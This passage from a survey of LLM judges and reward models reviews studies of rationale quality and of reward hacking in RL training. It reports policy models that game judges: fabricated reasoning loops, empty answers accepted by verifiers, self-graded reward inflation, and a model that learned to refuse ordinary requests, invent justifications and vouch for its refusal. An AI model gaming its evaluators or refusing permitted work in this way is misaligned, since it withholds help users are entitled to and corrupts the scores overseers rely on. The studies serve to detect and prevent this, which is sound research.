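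A judge then sees the same two responses, lists five reasons in order of importance and gives its verdict. Another model compares every human reason i with every reason j from the judge and assigns a score s_ij from 0 to 1. A score of 1 means both reasons identify the same problem with the same key evidence. A reason that is missing, contradicted or too vague to locate in the text scores 0.

Each reason can count in only one match, so a single broad remark can't earn credit for several human points. The best set of matches determines the result:

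S = max Σ s_ij

rationale consistency = average of S / H

The sum runs over the matched pairs, H is the number of human reasons for a comparison, and the average runs over all comparisons. Suppose an engineer gives three reasons for rejecting draft B: it resends payments without recognizing repeats, it doesn't say who starts the switch to the second data center, and it leaves out the identity service. A judge writes that B's resending and switching steps are incomplete, which half matches each of the first two reasons. It also writes that the identity service is missing, which fully matches the third. The first remark can count only once, so S is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 and the consistency is 1.5/3 = 0.5. If that remark could count twice, the consistency would be 0.67.

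One of the comparisons shows how far verdicts and reasons can diverge. The prompt asked for ads for a product called Tips, with the message that playing a game in advance relieves stress and a limit of 100. The expert, who read the limit as 100 characters, preferred response B and gave four reasons:

- Response A leaves out the name Tips.
- Response A uses hashtags, which don't suit the ads.
- Response A exceeds 100 characters, while B stays below.
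- Response B leaves out the idea of playing in advance, which counts against the winner.

Two OpenAI models, o3-mini and o3, also preferred B. The smaller model, o3-mini, cited B's emoji, its clearly labeled options and its heading "Under 100 Characters", without counting the characters. It matched none of the four human reasons. The larger model, o3, matched three by noting that A was too long, that A omitted the name and that B omitted the idea of playing in advance.

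Wang and colleagues tested 19 models this way. Across the whole benchmark, o3-mini picked the right winner about as often as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Even the best models scored only about 0.4 on consistency. The paper calls this pattern "deceptive alignment", which usually describes a model that hides its aims. The experiments don't involve hidden aims, and a shortcut that training never penalized is enough to explain the results.

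The measure seems stable. Replacing the model that matches the reasons hardly changed the scores (R² = 0.983). Judges also ranked in a similar order on 207 creative-writing comparisons annotated by other people (rank correlation 0.85). But the measure tracks agreement with human explanations, so it is useful only if those explanations contain the right reasons.

### When a different reason is also a good one

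An expert's explanation includes only what the expert noticed and wrote down. One engineer might reject a payments design because it can charge customers twice, and another because its ledger can lose a payment. If both faults are real, a judge that mentions only the second has a good reason but gets no credit when scored against the first engineer's explanation.

The maximum score is also below 1 for some comparisons. A judge limited to five reasons can match at most five of seven human points, or 0.71. A score of 0.4 therefore means that judges miss most of the points experts considered worth mentioning, not that 60% of what judges write is wrong.

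Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, use a less demanding test. For each correct verdict, a model checks whether the rationale identifies the main reason in a reference explanation. If it doesn't, the verdict counts as spuriously correct. The results on HelpSteer3 show that judges with similar accuracy can differ greatly in their reasons:

| Judge | Correct verdicts | Share of correct verdicts with the wrong reason |
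|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with thinking | 76.0% | 11.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with thinking | 79.9% | 12.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with thinking | 77.5% | 29.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 76.5% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% |
| RRM-32B, trained specially as a judge | 74.7% | 59.0% |

GPT-OSS-120B was the stronger of the two training judges in the rubric study by Mahmoud and colleagues.

Lai and colleagues acknowledge that one verdict can have several valid reasons, but consider this a small problem in practice. They argue that if many good explanations existed, strong models' rationales would often differ from the reference, which rarely happens. However, Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the references and checked the rationales against them. Strong models may agree with Gemini because the reasons are objective, or because the models have learned similar habits.

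Sun and colleagues avoid the problem by using no reference explanation. Their method, DECERT, treats a rationale as an argument and gives it three scores between 0 and 1.

Soundness measures whether the claims in a rationale are true and follow from each other. A language model splits the rationale into single claims and records which claims depend on others. A second model checks each claim against the evidence it cites and the claims it builds on, and a conclusion can't score higher than its weakest premise.

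Coverage measures whether the rationale addresses the important issues. A model reads the prompt and the two responses, without seeing any rationale, and lists up to six important issues. The rationale earns credit for each issue it addresses with a sound claim, weighted by the issue's importance.

Decision support measures whether the verdict follows from the comparison. Suppose recovery has a weight of 0.5, latency 0.3 and clarity 0.2, and each criterion gets a value from −1 (B is better) to +1 (A is better). A rationale for preferring A shows that A is better on recovery and that the two tie on clarity, but omits latency. DECERT assumes the worst case, that B is better on latency. The total is 0.5 − 0.3 + 0 = 0.2, which still favors A. If the rationale had instead shown that A is better on latency and omitted recovery, the total would be 0.3 − 0.5 + 0 = −0.2, so the preference for A wouldn't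 follow. Rescaling the totals to run from 0 to 1 gives decision support scores of 0.6 and 0.4.

A rationale's overall quality is the cube root of the product of its three scores, so high scores on two can't make up for a very low score on the third. For each comparison, Sun and colleagues collected eight rationales from two models. When all eight reached the correct verdict, and the judge would therefore learn nothing from training on verdicts alone, they trained it to prefer the best rationale over the worst.

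With Qwen3-8B as the judge, DECERT raised accuracy on JudgeBench, a test of difficult comparisons, to 52.0%, from 48.3% with verdict-only training. A comparison counts as correct only if the judge picks the better response in both presentation orders. In a separate test, agreement with human reasons rose from 0.21 to 0.26, although DECERT had used no human explanations. This is some evidence that the two approaches measure related things.

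The most direct evidence comes from editing the responses. In 1,000 comparisons, Sun and colleagues changed one response so that an important issue no longer applied or a new one appeared, then checked whether the judge's rationale changed to match. The share of rationales that changed to match rose from 64.5% to 88.9% for a judge built on Llama 3.1 and from 87.2% to 93.4% for one built on Qwen3. Even a rationale that changes correctly with the response may not describe how the model reached its verdict.

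DECERT's main weakness is that it relies on a model to identify which issues matter. If that model misses the loophole in the rental rule, which exempts anyone who registers an address, a rationale that omits it can still get full marks for coverage.

### Convincing arguments for wrong verdicts

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) found that reading a judge's rationales to see whether they support its verdicts reveals very little about whether the verdicts are right. Its benchmark has 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. A person compared each pair on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, choosing the better response or a tie each time and explaining the choice. Twelve models then judged the same pairs.

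In a follow-up test, annotators read 390 of the judges' rationales in English, Norwegian and Urdu and tried to work out which verdict each one supported, without seeing the prompts or the responses. When the judge's verdict was wrong, they identified that verdict from 87% of the rationales and the correct one from only 2%. So most of these rationales argued coherently for the wrong answer. They also covered less of the human reasoning than rationales for correct verdicts did, but a reader can't notice that without the human reasons.

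Asking for a rationale didn't reliably improve the verdicts either. Adding rationales raised the average accuracy score (macro-F1) by 1.4 points when judges graded all five criteria in one request, mostly because three weak models gave more readable verdicts. It lowered the score by 1.5 points when each criterion had its own request. Rationales are useful in practice because someone can check them against the drafts.

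Using more judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The five best judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.46 among themselves and 0.28 with the labels (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). On 8.9% of the verdicts, all five gave the same answer and it differed from the human label. A majority vote of the five did slightly worse than the best single judge.

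This weakens Lai and colleagues' argument that agreement among strong models shows the reasons to be objective. But Mikhailov and colleagues couldn't measure how often people disagree, because one person labeled each pair and another reviewed it. And in 57% of the unanimous errors, the judges preferred one response where the person saw a tie, which is a milder mistake than picking the worse response.

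An agent's written reasoning can also sway a judge when the agent's actions stay the same, as *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found.

### Rewarding the judge for its reasons

If verdict-only training allows bad reasons, an obvious remedy is to make the reward depend on the reasons too. Wang and colleagues multiply two rewards:

R = R_rationale × R_verdict

The verdict reward is 1 or 0. The rationale reward is higher when the judge finds more of the human reasons and puts them near the top of its list. For each matching reason at position k, a program calculates the share of the first k reasons that match, then adds up these shares and divides the total by the number of human reasons. Suppose there are four human reasons and the judge matches three of them, at positions 1, 2 and 4. The reward is (1 + 1 + 0.75)/4 = 0.69. If the matches were at positions 3, 4 and 5, the reward would be 0.36.

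The rewards are multiplied together, so the judge gets no reward for good reasons when its verdict is wrong. Wang and colleagues also tried the rationale reward alone, but the judge then gave verdicts that didn't follow from its reasons.

| Judge's training | Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | Rationale consistency, creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 23.9% |
| Verdict only | 21.1% | 16.8% |
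| Verdict times rationale | 37.2% | 25.3% |

Training on verdicts alone made the judge's reasons worse. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%, while with the combined reward it fell to 0.05%. Both judges earned nearly the same verdict reward throughout training, so a developer who watched only the verdicts would have missed the difference.

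Better reasons also made the judge more accurate. On JudgeBench, the 30-billion-parameter judge scored 82.0% when trained with the combined reward and 75.7% when trained on verdicts alone. Wang and colleagues also used each judge to train a policy model, which scored 69.1 on Arena-Hard creative writing with the combined-reward judge and 62.0 with the verdict-only judge.

The judge became more consistent mostly on the kind of data it had trained on. On creative writing, its consistency was only 1.4 points higher than the untrained judge's. It may have partly learned what HelpSteer3's annotators tend to mention. The method also needs a human explanation for every training comparison. Wang and colleagues think organizing these explanations as separate points adds little work for annotators who already write them, but few companies have thousands of explained comparisons of payments architectures.

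R-Align needs fewer human labels. Its judge gets a reward of 1 only if its verdict is correct and its rationale matches a reference explanation, and 0 otherwise. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references. For HelpSteer3, it combined reviews that people had written. For the other datasets, it was told which response had won and explained why. GPT-OSS-120B checked the judge's rationales during training.

On HelpSteer3, R-Align training cut the share of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts that had the wrong reason from 40.0% to 29.2%, while verdict-only training raised it to 46.9%. A policy model trained with the R-Align judge averaged 61.7 on eight benchmarks, compared with 59.4 for one trained with the verdict-only judge. The method's weak point is its reference explanations, which Gemini 3 Pro writes. Models write convincing arguments for wrong verdicts, so the explanation for a wrong label will probably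 look sound.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a judge to describe the errors it finds in a mathematical proof and score the proof 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, the judge's reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and an expert's, so it could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score and inventing the flaw. The researchers then trained a second model to check whether the errors the judge described were real and justified its score, and multiplied the judge's reward by the second model's rating.

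The average quality of the judge's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. The second model measured that quality, so the improvement may partly reflect that model's preferences. Experts had to label both the proofs and the judge's analyses of them.

Later, the method took over labeling from the experts. The judge analyzes each new proof several times, and the second model checks every reported error. If enough analyses report real errors, the proof gets the lowest score those analyses gave. If no analysis finds a real error, the proof counts as correct. Unclear cases go to experts or are dropped from the dataset. In the last two rounds of training, the method supplied all the labels, and in spot checks they agreed well with expert judgments.

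Having a second model check the judge's criticisms works because confirming an error is easier than finding one. This is often true of a payments architecture, where a model that didn't notice the risk of double charging may still be able to confirm it once the judge has pointed to the step that resends payments. But when the judge overlooks a fault and credits the draft, as with false credits in rubric grading, the second model has no criticism to check. Having the judge analyze the draft several times catches some of these faults, but not those it misses every time.

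### Where judges and experts disagree

Most of the evidence so far comes from chat responses and mathematics. A few small studies compare judges with professionals on work closer to the two examples.

In *Vibe Patenting* (Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues, 2026), a judge and a patent attorney independently scored 22 patent drafts from 1 to 10. The judge scored each draft five times, and the researchers averaged the results.

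| Quality | Correlation with the attorney | Judge's average minus the attorney's |
|---|---|---|
| Figures | 0.83 | +2.61 |
| Technical disclosure | 0.62 | +3.41 |
| Readiness for filing | 0.21 | +1.57 |
| Strength of the claims | 0.10 | +0.06 |
| Resilience to the patent office's objections | 0.04 | +1.58 |
| Overall | 0.72 | +1.85 |

The correlation is near zero for the claims, which define what the patent protects, and for how well the draft would survive official examination, even though the overall correlation looks encouraging. With only 22 independent drafts, these estimates are rough. The 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.5 for the claims and from 0.6 to 0.9 for the figures. The attorney and the judge also each gave the drafts very similar scores for the claims, so the drafts may have differed too little to rank.

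The two columns matter for different uses. GRPO cancels an error that raises every score in a group equally, so generous scores for figures would do little harm there if the judge still ranked the drafts correctly, but they would do harm in a gate that requires at least 7 points. The scores for claims are almost exactly right on average, but they are poor predictors of which draft the attorney would prefer, and training depends on that ranking.

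A judge that does well on one kind of task can do badly on another within the same profession. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PLAWBENCH*, created 850 tasks from Chinese legal practice with about 12,500 rubric items. To choose a judge, they ran a pilot on at least 10% of the questions from each legal field, with three experts grading each answer. The table shows each judge's correlation with the experts:

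| Judge | Case analysis | Document drafting | Consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.86 |

GPT-5.1 did worst on consultation, where a good answer asks a confused client for the missing facts. Qwen3-Max did best on consultation and worst on case analysis. Shi and colleagues chose Gemini 3 Pro. The benchmark has only 40 drafting tasks and 60 consultations, so the pilot may have included just a few of each.

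An LLM judge can also be less reliable when the documents it rates are thin. In *Using LLMs to Evaluate Architecture Documents* (Elberzhager, Gerbershagen and Ginkel, 2026), two software architects and an LLM judge rated the documentation of two projects against 25 statements, such as that the documentation justifies the key design decisions. On the well-documented project, the judge's ratings differed from the architects' average by 27%, and its three runs mostly agreed. On the thinly documented project, the difference was 43%, the runs varied more, and the judge gave no result for three statements.

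The judge reliably recognized simple qualities but handled complex relationships less well. R2ABench found a similar weakness with connections in models that draw architectures. The judge used Qwen2 and Llama 3.1, which are now old. A keyword filter may also have removed relevant passages before they reached the judge.

A model may grade poorly even when given official grading criteria. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on the entrance exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. In the written part, each model drafted a judgment on an unfamiliar case. The official committee graded the judgments, and so did GPT-4o, using eight criteria from the committee's documents.

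The committee failed every model, and GPT-4o's scores often differed from the committee's. Karp and colleagues list incorrect legal citations and weak arguments among the models' main faults. GPT-4o could easily miss incorrect citations because it had no legal database to check them against. The study shows why a developer should test a judge even when its criteria come from the experts. It used only one case, a few answers and an old judge, so it can't show how well current judges would do.

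### Counting errors in each direction

These four studies mostly report correlations or average differences, which don't show whether a judge is too generous or too strict on a particular criterion. For yes-or-no criteria, a developer can count the two errors separately. Suppose experts grade 100 payments drafts on whether the recovery plan is sound. They accept 60 and reject 40, and two judges grade the same drafts:

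| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sound plans credited | 54 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| Unsound plans credited (false credits) | 12 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Agreement with the experts | 82% | 82% |
| False credit rate | 30% | 10% |
| False rejection rate | 10% | 23% |

The agreement is identical, but judge 2 is probably the better choice for training. A false credit lets the policy model earn points without writing a sound plan, whereas a false rejection only withholds points from a good plan, which slows learning and may push the model toward a narrower style.

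The number of rejected drafts limits how precisely a developer can estimate the false credit rate. With 12 false credits in 40 unsound plans, the 95% interval runs from about 16% to 44%. If experts had rejected only ten plans, the interval would be about twice as wide. A test set therefore needs many drafts that fail each criterion.

### A procedure for testing a judge

1. Collect drafts from the policy model that the judge will grade, because the judge has to recognize that model's mistakes. Include weak and strong drafts and a few by people. Remove anything that reveals who wrote a draft, and shuffle them.
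2. Have at least two experts grade every draft on every criterion. They shouldn't see the judge's verdicts or each other's. Ask them to mark the passage that decided each verdict. How often the experts agree with each other is a realistic target for the judge, and a study with one attorney can't measure it.
3. Run the judge several times with the prompt and settings it will have in training. If its verdict on the same draft changes from run to run, training will treat that noise as a difference in quality.
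4. For each criterion, count the false credits and false rejections. Don't rely on an overall score, which can hide a criterion on which the judge is no better than chance.
5. Read a sample of the rationales, including those for correct verdicts, and compare them with the passages that the experts marked. If a judge accepts a recovery plan for its headings, record that as a failure. If it gives a reason that the experts didn't mention, have them decide whether the reason is valid.
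6. Plant errors. Take drafts that the experts accepted and add one serious fault to each. For example, delete the identity service from a latency budget, remove the key that lets the gateway recognize repeated payments, or change the rental rule so that anyone who registers an address counts as a resident. Make harmless changes to other drafts, such as rewording a heading. The judge passes if it rejects the faulty drafts for the right reason and its verdicts on the others stay the same.
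7. Decide separately for each criterion whether to use the judge. If the experts agree with each other but not with the judge, reword the criterion, give the judge more information or try a stronger model. Then test again on graded drafts that played no part in the changes, since a prompt adjusted to one set of drafts will look better on that set than it really is.

Because the tester already knows the right answer, a developer can make hundreds of planted errors from a few accepted drafts. These errors may be easier to spot than the faults a policy model produces by itself, so a judge that misses them is clearly unfit, but one that catches them still has to pass the comparison with experts. Even a judge that passes both tests may become unreliable once the policy model starts adapting to it.

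## How a policy model learns reasoning that satisfies only the reward model

Testing a judge on a fixed set of drafts measures how well it grades what the policy model writes at the time of the test. Training then shifts the policy model's writing toward higher scores. An error that raises the score of one draft in a thousand during the test can affect most drafts later in the run, because training makes such drafts more common.

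### How the loop forms

Suppose the payments rubric requires that the second data center can carry the full load at the busiest hour. A sound draft would state the number of payments per second at that hour and show that the second site can process them. A loop can start with a weaker draft:

1. By chance, one of eight drafts gives no figures. It argues that the second site can carry the load because it has the same design as the first. This sounds reasonable, but two sites with the same design can have very different numbers of servers.
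2. The judge looks for a reason to believe the claim, finds one, and marks the criterion as met. Its rationale repeats the draft's argument.
3. The draft scores above the group average, so the update makes its tokens more likely, including those of the argument.
4. The argument appears in more of the next drafts, the judge accepts it again, and the cycle repeats.

The result is an ungrounded reasoning loop. The judge scores the policy model's reasoning highly, and training on that score reinforces the reasoning, but nothing checks either the reasoning or the score against facts outside the text, such as the actual number of servers.

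The weak argument is also easier to reuse than a sound one. The policy model can add it to any design, while a calculation supports the claim only if the second site is large enough. If the judge gives both the same credit, the update does not favor the sound argument, which is harder to make.

A loop like this can go unnoticed for a long time and then seem to appear suddenly. As a simplified example, suppose 2% of drafts contain the argument at first, and each update raises its odds by 5%. The share of drafts containing it rises to 13% after 40 updates, 50% after 80, and 98% after 160.

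*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, uses the term "fabricated reasoning" for steps that look sound to a reward model but have no connection to the final answer. Yang and colleagues, in their survey of training beyond human supervision, add that a reward becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors as it depends less on independent evidence. The policy model and its evaluator can then adapt to each other while performance under independent criteria stalls or declines. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites a similar case in which one model repeatedly judged another's work, and the evaluation score kept rising while the quality of the work fell.

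### Why the winning draft is usually overrated

The highest-scoring draft tends to be one the judge overrated, even if the judge has no bias. Suppose eight drafts all have a true quality of 0.6, and the judge's scores contain random, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest of eight such errors averages 1.42 standard deviations, so the top score averages about 0.74, which is 0.14 above the draft's true quality. With four drafts the excess would be about 0.10, and with sixteen about 0.18.

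Errors of this kind slow training without pushing it in any particular direction. The winning draft was lucky, and the policy model can't learn to reproduce luck because it isn't a property of the text. Over many prompts, the lucky and unlucky drafts roughly cancel out. A developer can also cut the excess to about 0.07 by grading every draft four times and averaging the scores.

Suppose the judge also gives an extra 0.1 to drafts that contain the unsupported capacity argument, and four of the eight drafts contain it. Without random error, those four would score 0.7 and the others 0.6, for advantages of +1 and −1. With random error, the average advantages are only about half as large, but they still favor the drafts with the argument on every prompt. This bias doesn't cancel out, and grading each draft four times would make it larger relative to the random error.

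### Scores for every step of the reasoning

A policy model can learn to satisfy a reward model without reasoning correctly, even when the reward model grades the reasoning itself. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, either as well as or instead of the final answer. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used these scores as the only reward for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy model working on AIME competition problems. The scores rose above 0.9 out of 1, but fewer than 4% of the answers were correct. The researchers attribute about 43% of the increase in score to style.

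A model that small can barely solve AIME problems even before this training, so the low accuracy doesn't show that training harmed it. The reward is more informative, because it came close to its maximum without the model learning to solve the problems.

The policy model learned a different kind of empty reasoning from each of the two families of reward models. It wrote elaborate but flawed solutions when trained with the Skywork model, which estimates the chance of success after each step, and almost nothing when trained with the Qwen model. The Qwen result makes sense because a solution's score was that of its worst step, so a text with hardly any content had little in it that could lower the score.

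Before training, Tiwari and colleagues had also edited finished solutions to see how the scores changed. Rewording a solution barely changed its score, as should be the case with a good reward model. But pairing a solution with an unrelated question barely changed the Qwen model's scores either. A payments judge with the same weakness would give credit to a well-argued recovery plan written for a different system.

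### The Meta and Yale study

In mathematics, a known answer can expose reasoning that satisfies only the reward model. For open-ended work, the usual safeguard is a reference score from a stronger judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, Meta and Yale, March 2026) shows that this safeguard can fail. The researchers used GPT-OSS-120B as the reference judge to assign scores from 0 to 9 to about 164,000 responses to a broad mix of prompts. They then trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce those scores.

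Some of these judges learned to output a score directly. Others learned to reason before scoring, through two stages of training. They first imitated the reference judge's written reasoning and scores. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for scores close to the reference judge's, but this stage mainly taught them to finish their output in the right format.

Each judge then supplied the scores used to train three policy models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Training lasted up to 1,200 steps, and the reference judge scored the trained models' responses to 1,000 prompts not used in training.

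With judges that didn't reason, the training score usually reached its maximum of 9, while the reference score eventually fell. This happened with judges of every size, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. With larger judges, the reference score peaked higher and started to fall later.

Liu and colleagues tried two common remedies on the 14-billion-parameter judge. In one test, the reference judge wrote a rubric for each prompt, and the smaller judge used it in both its own training and the policy model's. In the other, they added a KL penalty on drift from the original policy model, at four strengths from 0.001 to 0.1. Neither prevented the hacking. A KL penalty limits how far the policy model moves, whether toward better work or toward an exploit.

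By contrast, the reference scores of policy models trained with the larger reasoning judges rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then quickly climbed to a high level. The table compares the judges, with 100 meaning perfect agreement.

| Judge | Agreement with the reference judge | Reference score during policy training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell while the training score rose |
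| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell while the training score rose |
| 4B, reasoning learned without imitation | 85.1 | Fell while the training score rose |
| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | Fell while the training score rose |
| 8B, short reasoning (43 tokens on average) | 79.9 | Fell while the training score rose |
| 8B, medium reasoning (200 tokens) | 86.0 | Better, but below the two judges with long reasoning |
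| 4B, long reasoning | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, long reasoning (982 tokens) | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

A judge's agreement with the reference judge on a fixed test set barely predicted whether policy models would hack it. The 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics had the highest agreement, yet the policy models hacked it. The two 4-billion-parameter judges differed by less than one point in agreement but had opposite results. Reasoning wasn't enough by itself either. The reference score still declined with the smallest reasoning judge (1.7 billion parameters), although less severely than with its non-reasoning counterpart.

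A policy model built on Llama-3.1-8B learned to decline ordinary requests, invent a justification, and vouch for its own refusal. It did this consistently in more than 100 outputs that the researchers inspected. The reference judge gave such outputs high scores, even though its instructions warned against text crafted to earn a high score, and stronger warnings didn't fix this. A developer who saw only the scores would wrongly conclude that judges with long reasoning had solved the problem.

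The behavior also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. On the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares each response with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just below o3 (92.4%). The benchmark used different prompts and compared responses in pairs, whereas the training judge had scored them one at a time. On Arena-Hard's difficult technical prompts, the model scored only 39.1%. The other two policy models didn't do as well on the benchmark.

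In a smaller experiment with a pairwise reasoning judge, the policy model learned a different manipulation that worked on both sections of Arena-Hard. It scored 90.8% and 86.2% after the benchmark's correction for style. So when a model keeps its lead after that correction, as the policy models trained with repaired rubrics did, this is weak evidence that it hasn't hacked its judge.

One likely reason the reference score rose along with the training score is that the small judges learned the reference judge's weaknesses when they imitated its reasoning, so a text that exploited a small judge also exploited the reference judge. Consistent with this, exploits of the judges that learned to reason without imitation did not raise the reference score. Liu and colleagues emphasize a more favorable interpretation, that training on the reasoning process gives a judge better supervision than training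 on scores alone. Both explanations could be true. But the success against GPT-4.1, which the small judges never imitated, suggests that many language models share some weaknesses.

Lai and colleagues had earlier found that the reference judge often reached the correct verdict for the wrong reason, which suggested that it might be open to persuasion.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a developer's own report, describes a similar risk for models that predict how software will respond to an agent's actions. It warns that a policy model can learn to insert praise for itself into the predictions, which raises the judge's score without making them more accurate. The developers made part of the reward depend on a rule-based check, which such praise can't influence.

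### Predicting which error comes first

A judge may accept dozens of kinds of bad output, and a policy model will probably exploit only a few of them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted which one it would exploit first. An error can grow only if the policy model produces it and the judge accepts it, so they multiplied the two rates:

exposure = N · p · f

Here N is the number of responses per training step, p is the share of responses that contain the error, and f is how often the judge accepts it. The result is the expected number of rewarded errors per step. Suppose each step has 256 responses and the policy model can make three kinds of error:

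| Error | Share of responses | Acceptance by the judge | Rewarded responses per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 60% | 3.1 |
| B | 0.3% | 95% | 0.7 |
| C | 4% | 10% | 1.0 |

The policy model will probably exploit error A first, because that error earns about three rewards per step. The judge is worst at rejecting error B, and the policy model makes error C most often, but both earn fewer rewards per step.

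The test of the formula used mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Each judge saw the correct answer and had to decide whether the policy model's answer matched it. The experiment used errors that the judges already made, unlike experiments with deliberately biased judges. The policy model exploited these errors in 12 of the 36 main runs. The error exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest acceptance rate in only six, and the highest production rate in only two.

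Exposure also predicted when exploitation took hold. By then, the winning error had collected between 234 and 804 rewarded responses, and doubling its exposure roughly halved the number of steps needed to reach that point. In the main runs, no error with an exposure below 1.92 took hold within the 300 training steps.

### Why hard prompts matter

The policy model exploited errors only on hard prompts, which the original policy model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy prompts, which the original had solved five to seven times, some errors had exposures as high as 9.4, but the policy model never learned to exploit them.

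Part of the explanation is how GRPO computes advantages. If the judge accepts a share q of the responses in a group of eight, each accepted response gets this advantage:

A = √(7(1 − q) / 8q)

If the judge accepts only one of eight responses, that response gets an advantage of about 2.5, compared with about 0.5 each if it accepts six. These figures use the sample standard deviation, which is slightly larger than the version used earlier for the four payments drafts. A response wrongly accepted on a hard prompt is often the only one rewarded in its group, so it affects the update much more than one wrongly accepted on an easy prompt.

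To be reinforced, an error must also score better than the policy model's other responses. Its average advantage is approximately (f − q) / √(q(1 − q)), where f is the rate at which the judge accepts the error and q is the rate at which it accepts all responses. If f is 60%, the advantage is +1.0 when q is 20% and about −0.1 when q is 65%. Training therefore reinforces the error on hard prompts, where the judge accepts few responses, and slightly discourages it on easy ones.

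The same comparison applies later in a run, when the first error dominates and sets the average reward that other errors have to beat. In several runs, an error that the judge accepted even more often then replaced it. Exposure measured before training therefore predicts the first exploit but may not predict the next one.

Lyu and colleagues also repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one kind of error, and before each run they predicted which error would take hold. Three of the four predictions were correct. In the two runs where the rule blocked the error that had originally taken hold, a different error replaced it, only 10 steps later than the original had in one run and 20 in the other. Blocking exploits one at a time may therefore delay the problem only briefly.

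The setting limits how far these numbers apply. The policy model had 1.5 billion parameters and produced the errors by itself in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so exploitation never started without seeding. The researchers therefore added the errors to the policy model's fine-tuning data. In most runs, they made up about a quarter of that data. In six further runs they made up only 3% to 3.8%, and exposure still identified the first exploit every time.

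### A more accurate verifier that failed in training

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *From Accuracy to Robustness* that making a verifier more accurate can make it easier to exploit. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy model on mathematics. A rule-based checker graded each answer first, and a small language model reconsidered any answer the checker rejected, in case it was correct but written in an unexpected form.

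The researchers fine-tuned this small model to verify answers better. On a fixed test set, the share of correct answers it recognized rose from 0.49 to 0.62, and the share of its acceptances that were right rose from 0.68 to 0.73. In training, however, the version without fine-tuning worked better:

| Source of the reward | Best average accuracy on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Rule-based checker alone | 55.0 |
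| With the original small model | 57.3 |
| With the fine-tuned small model | 55.6 |

After about 450 training iterations with the fine-tuned verifier, the training score jumped while a reference score from GPT-4o fell steeply. The policy model had stopped solving the problems and was submitting answers with no mathematical content, and the verifier accepted them.

The test set contained ordinary attempts at the problems, so it couldn't show how the verifier would treat text that didn't attempt them. When Lyu and colleagues tested the same two verifiers, the fine-tuned one accepted two kinds of empty answer on more than 60% of problems, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%. In runs on hard prompts, policy models exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs and the original in one of three.

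The score from a verifier that gave only a verdict, without written reasoning, stayed within 0.004 of the reference score throughout training. Huang and colleagues suggest that a verifier that writes its reasons first is easier to mislead, because the answer it is checking can influence those reasons.

Whether a judge writes reasons probably matters less than whether it has independent information to compare the output with. The mathematical verifier compared a short answer with a correct one. The open-ended judges in the Meta and Yale study had only the prompt, the response and sometimes a rubric. This difference may explain why policy models hacked every judge in that study that didn't reason, which seems to contradict the verifier result.

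### Models that grade themselves

A policy model can also act as its own judge, which avoids the need for a second model but makes the judge even less independent of the policy. Africa and Ting (2025) tested the most extreme version in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* Two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, completed a task and then graded their own work, and the grade was the reward.

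If honest work would earn a grade of 0.2 and the model can always give itself a 1, inflating the grade adds 0.8 to its reward on every attempt. When the 8-billion-parameter model summarized news articles, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy, measured by word overlap with a reference summary, was about 0.05. When the reward was based on that external measure instead, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20.

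When models graded their own work and the grade affected their reward, they inflated their grades most on tasks where quality was hardest to define. The gap between grade and accuracy was about 0.92 for summaries, but about 0.20 for deciding whether a film review was positive. When the grade no longer affected the reward, the gap for summaries was still about 0.55. Removing the incentive stopped the additional inflation, but the models remained overconfident.

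In most forms of self-grading, the model judges its work in a separate step. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) asked a model whether its solution to a school mathematics problem was correct. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to "yes". At first, accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, nearly the same as with rewards based on the true answers.

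When they continued training well beyond that point, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The model's reasoning became formulaic and unrelated to the problems, with empty assurances that the answer was correct. This is the clearest direct example of an ungrounded reasoning loop. Because the problems had known answers, they could tell when the real gains ended.

Adding three other models as judges made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse, because the policy model learned to produce reasoning that most of the judges accepted. Accuracy stayed stable when the judge had the true answer on 10% of prompts, and it declined slightly instead of collapsing when the judge had it on only 1%.

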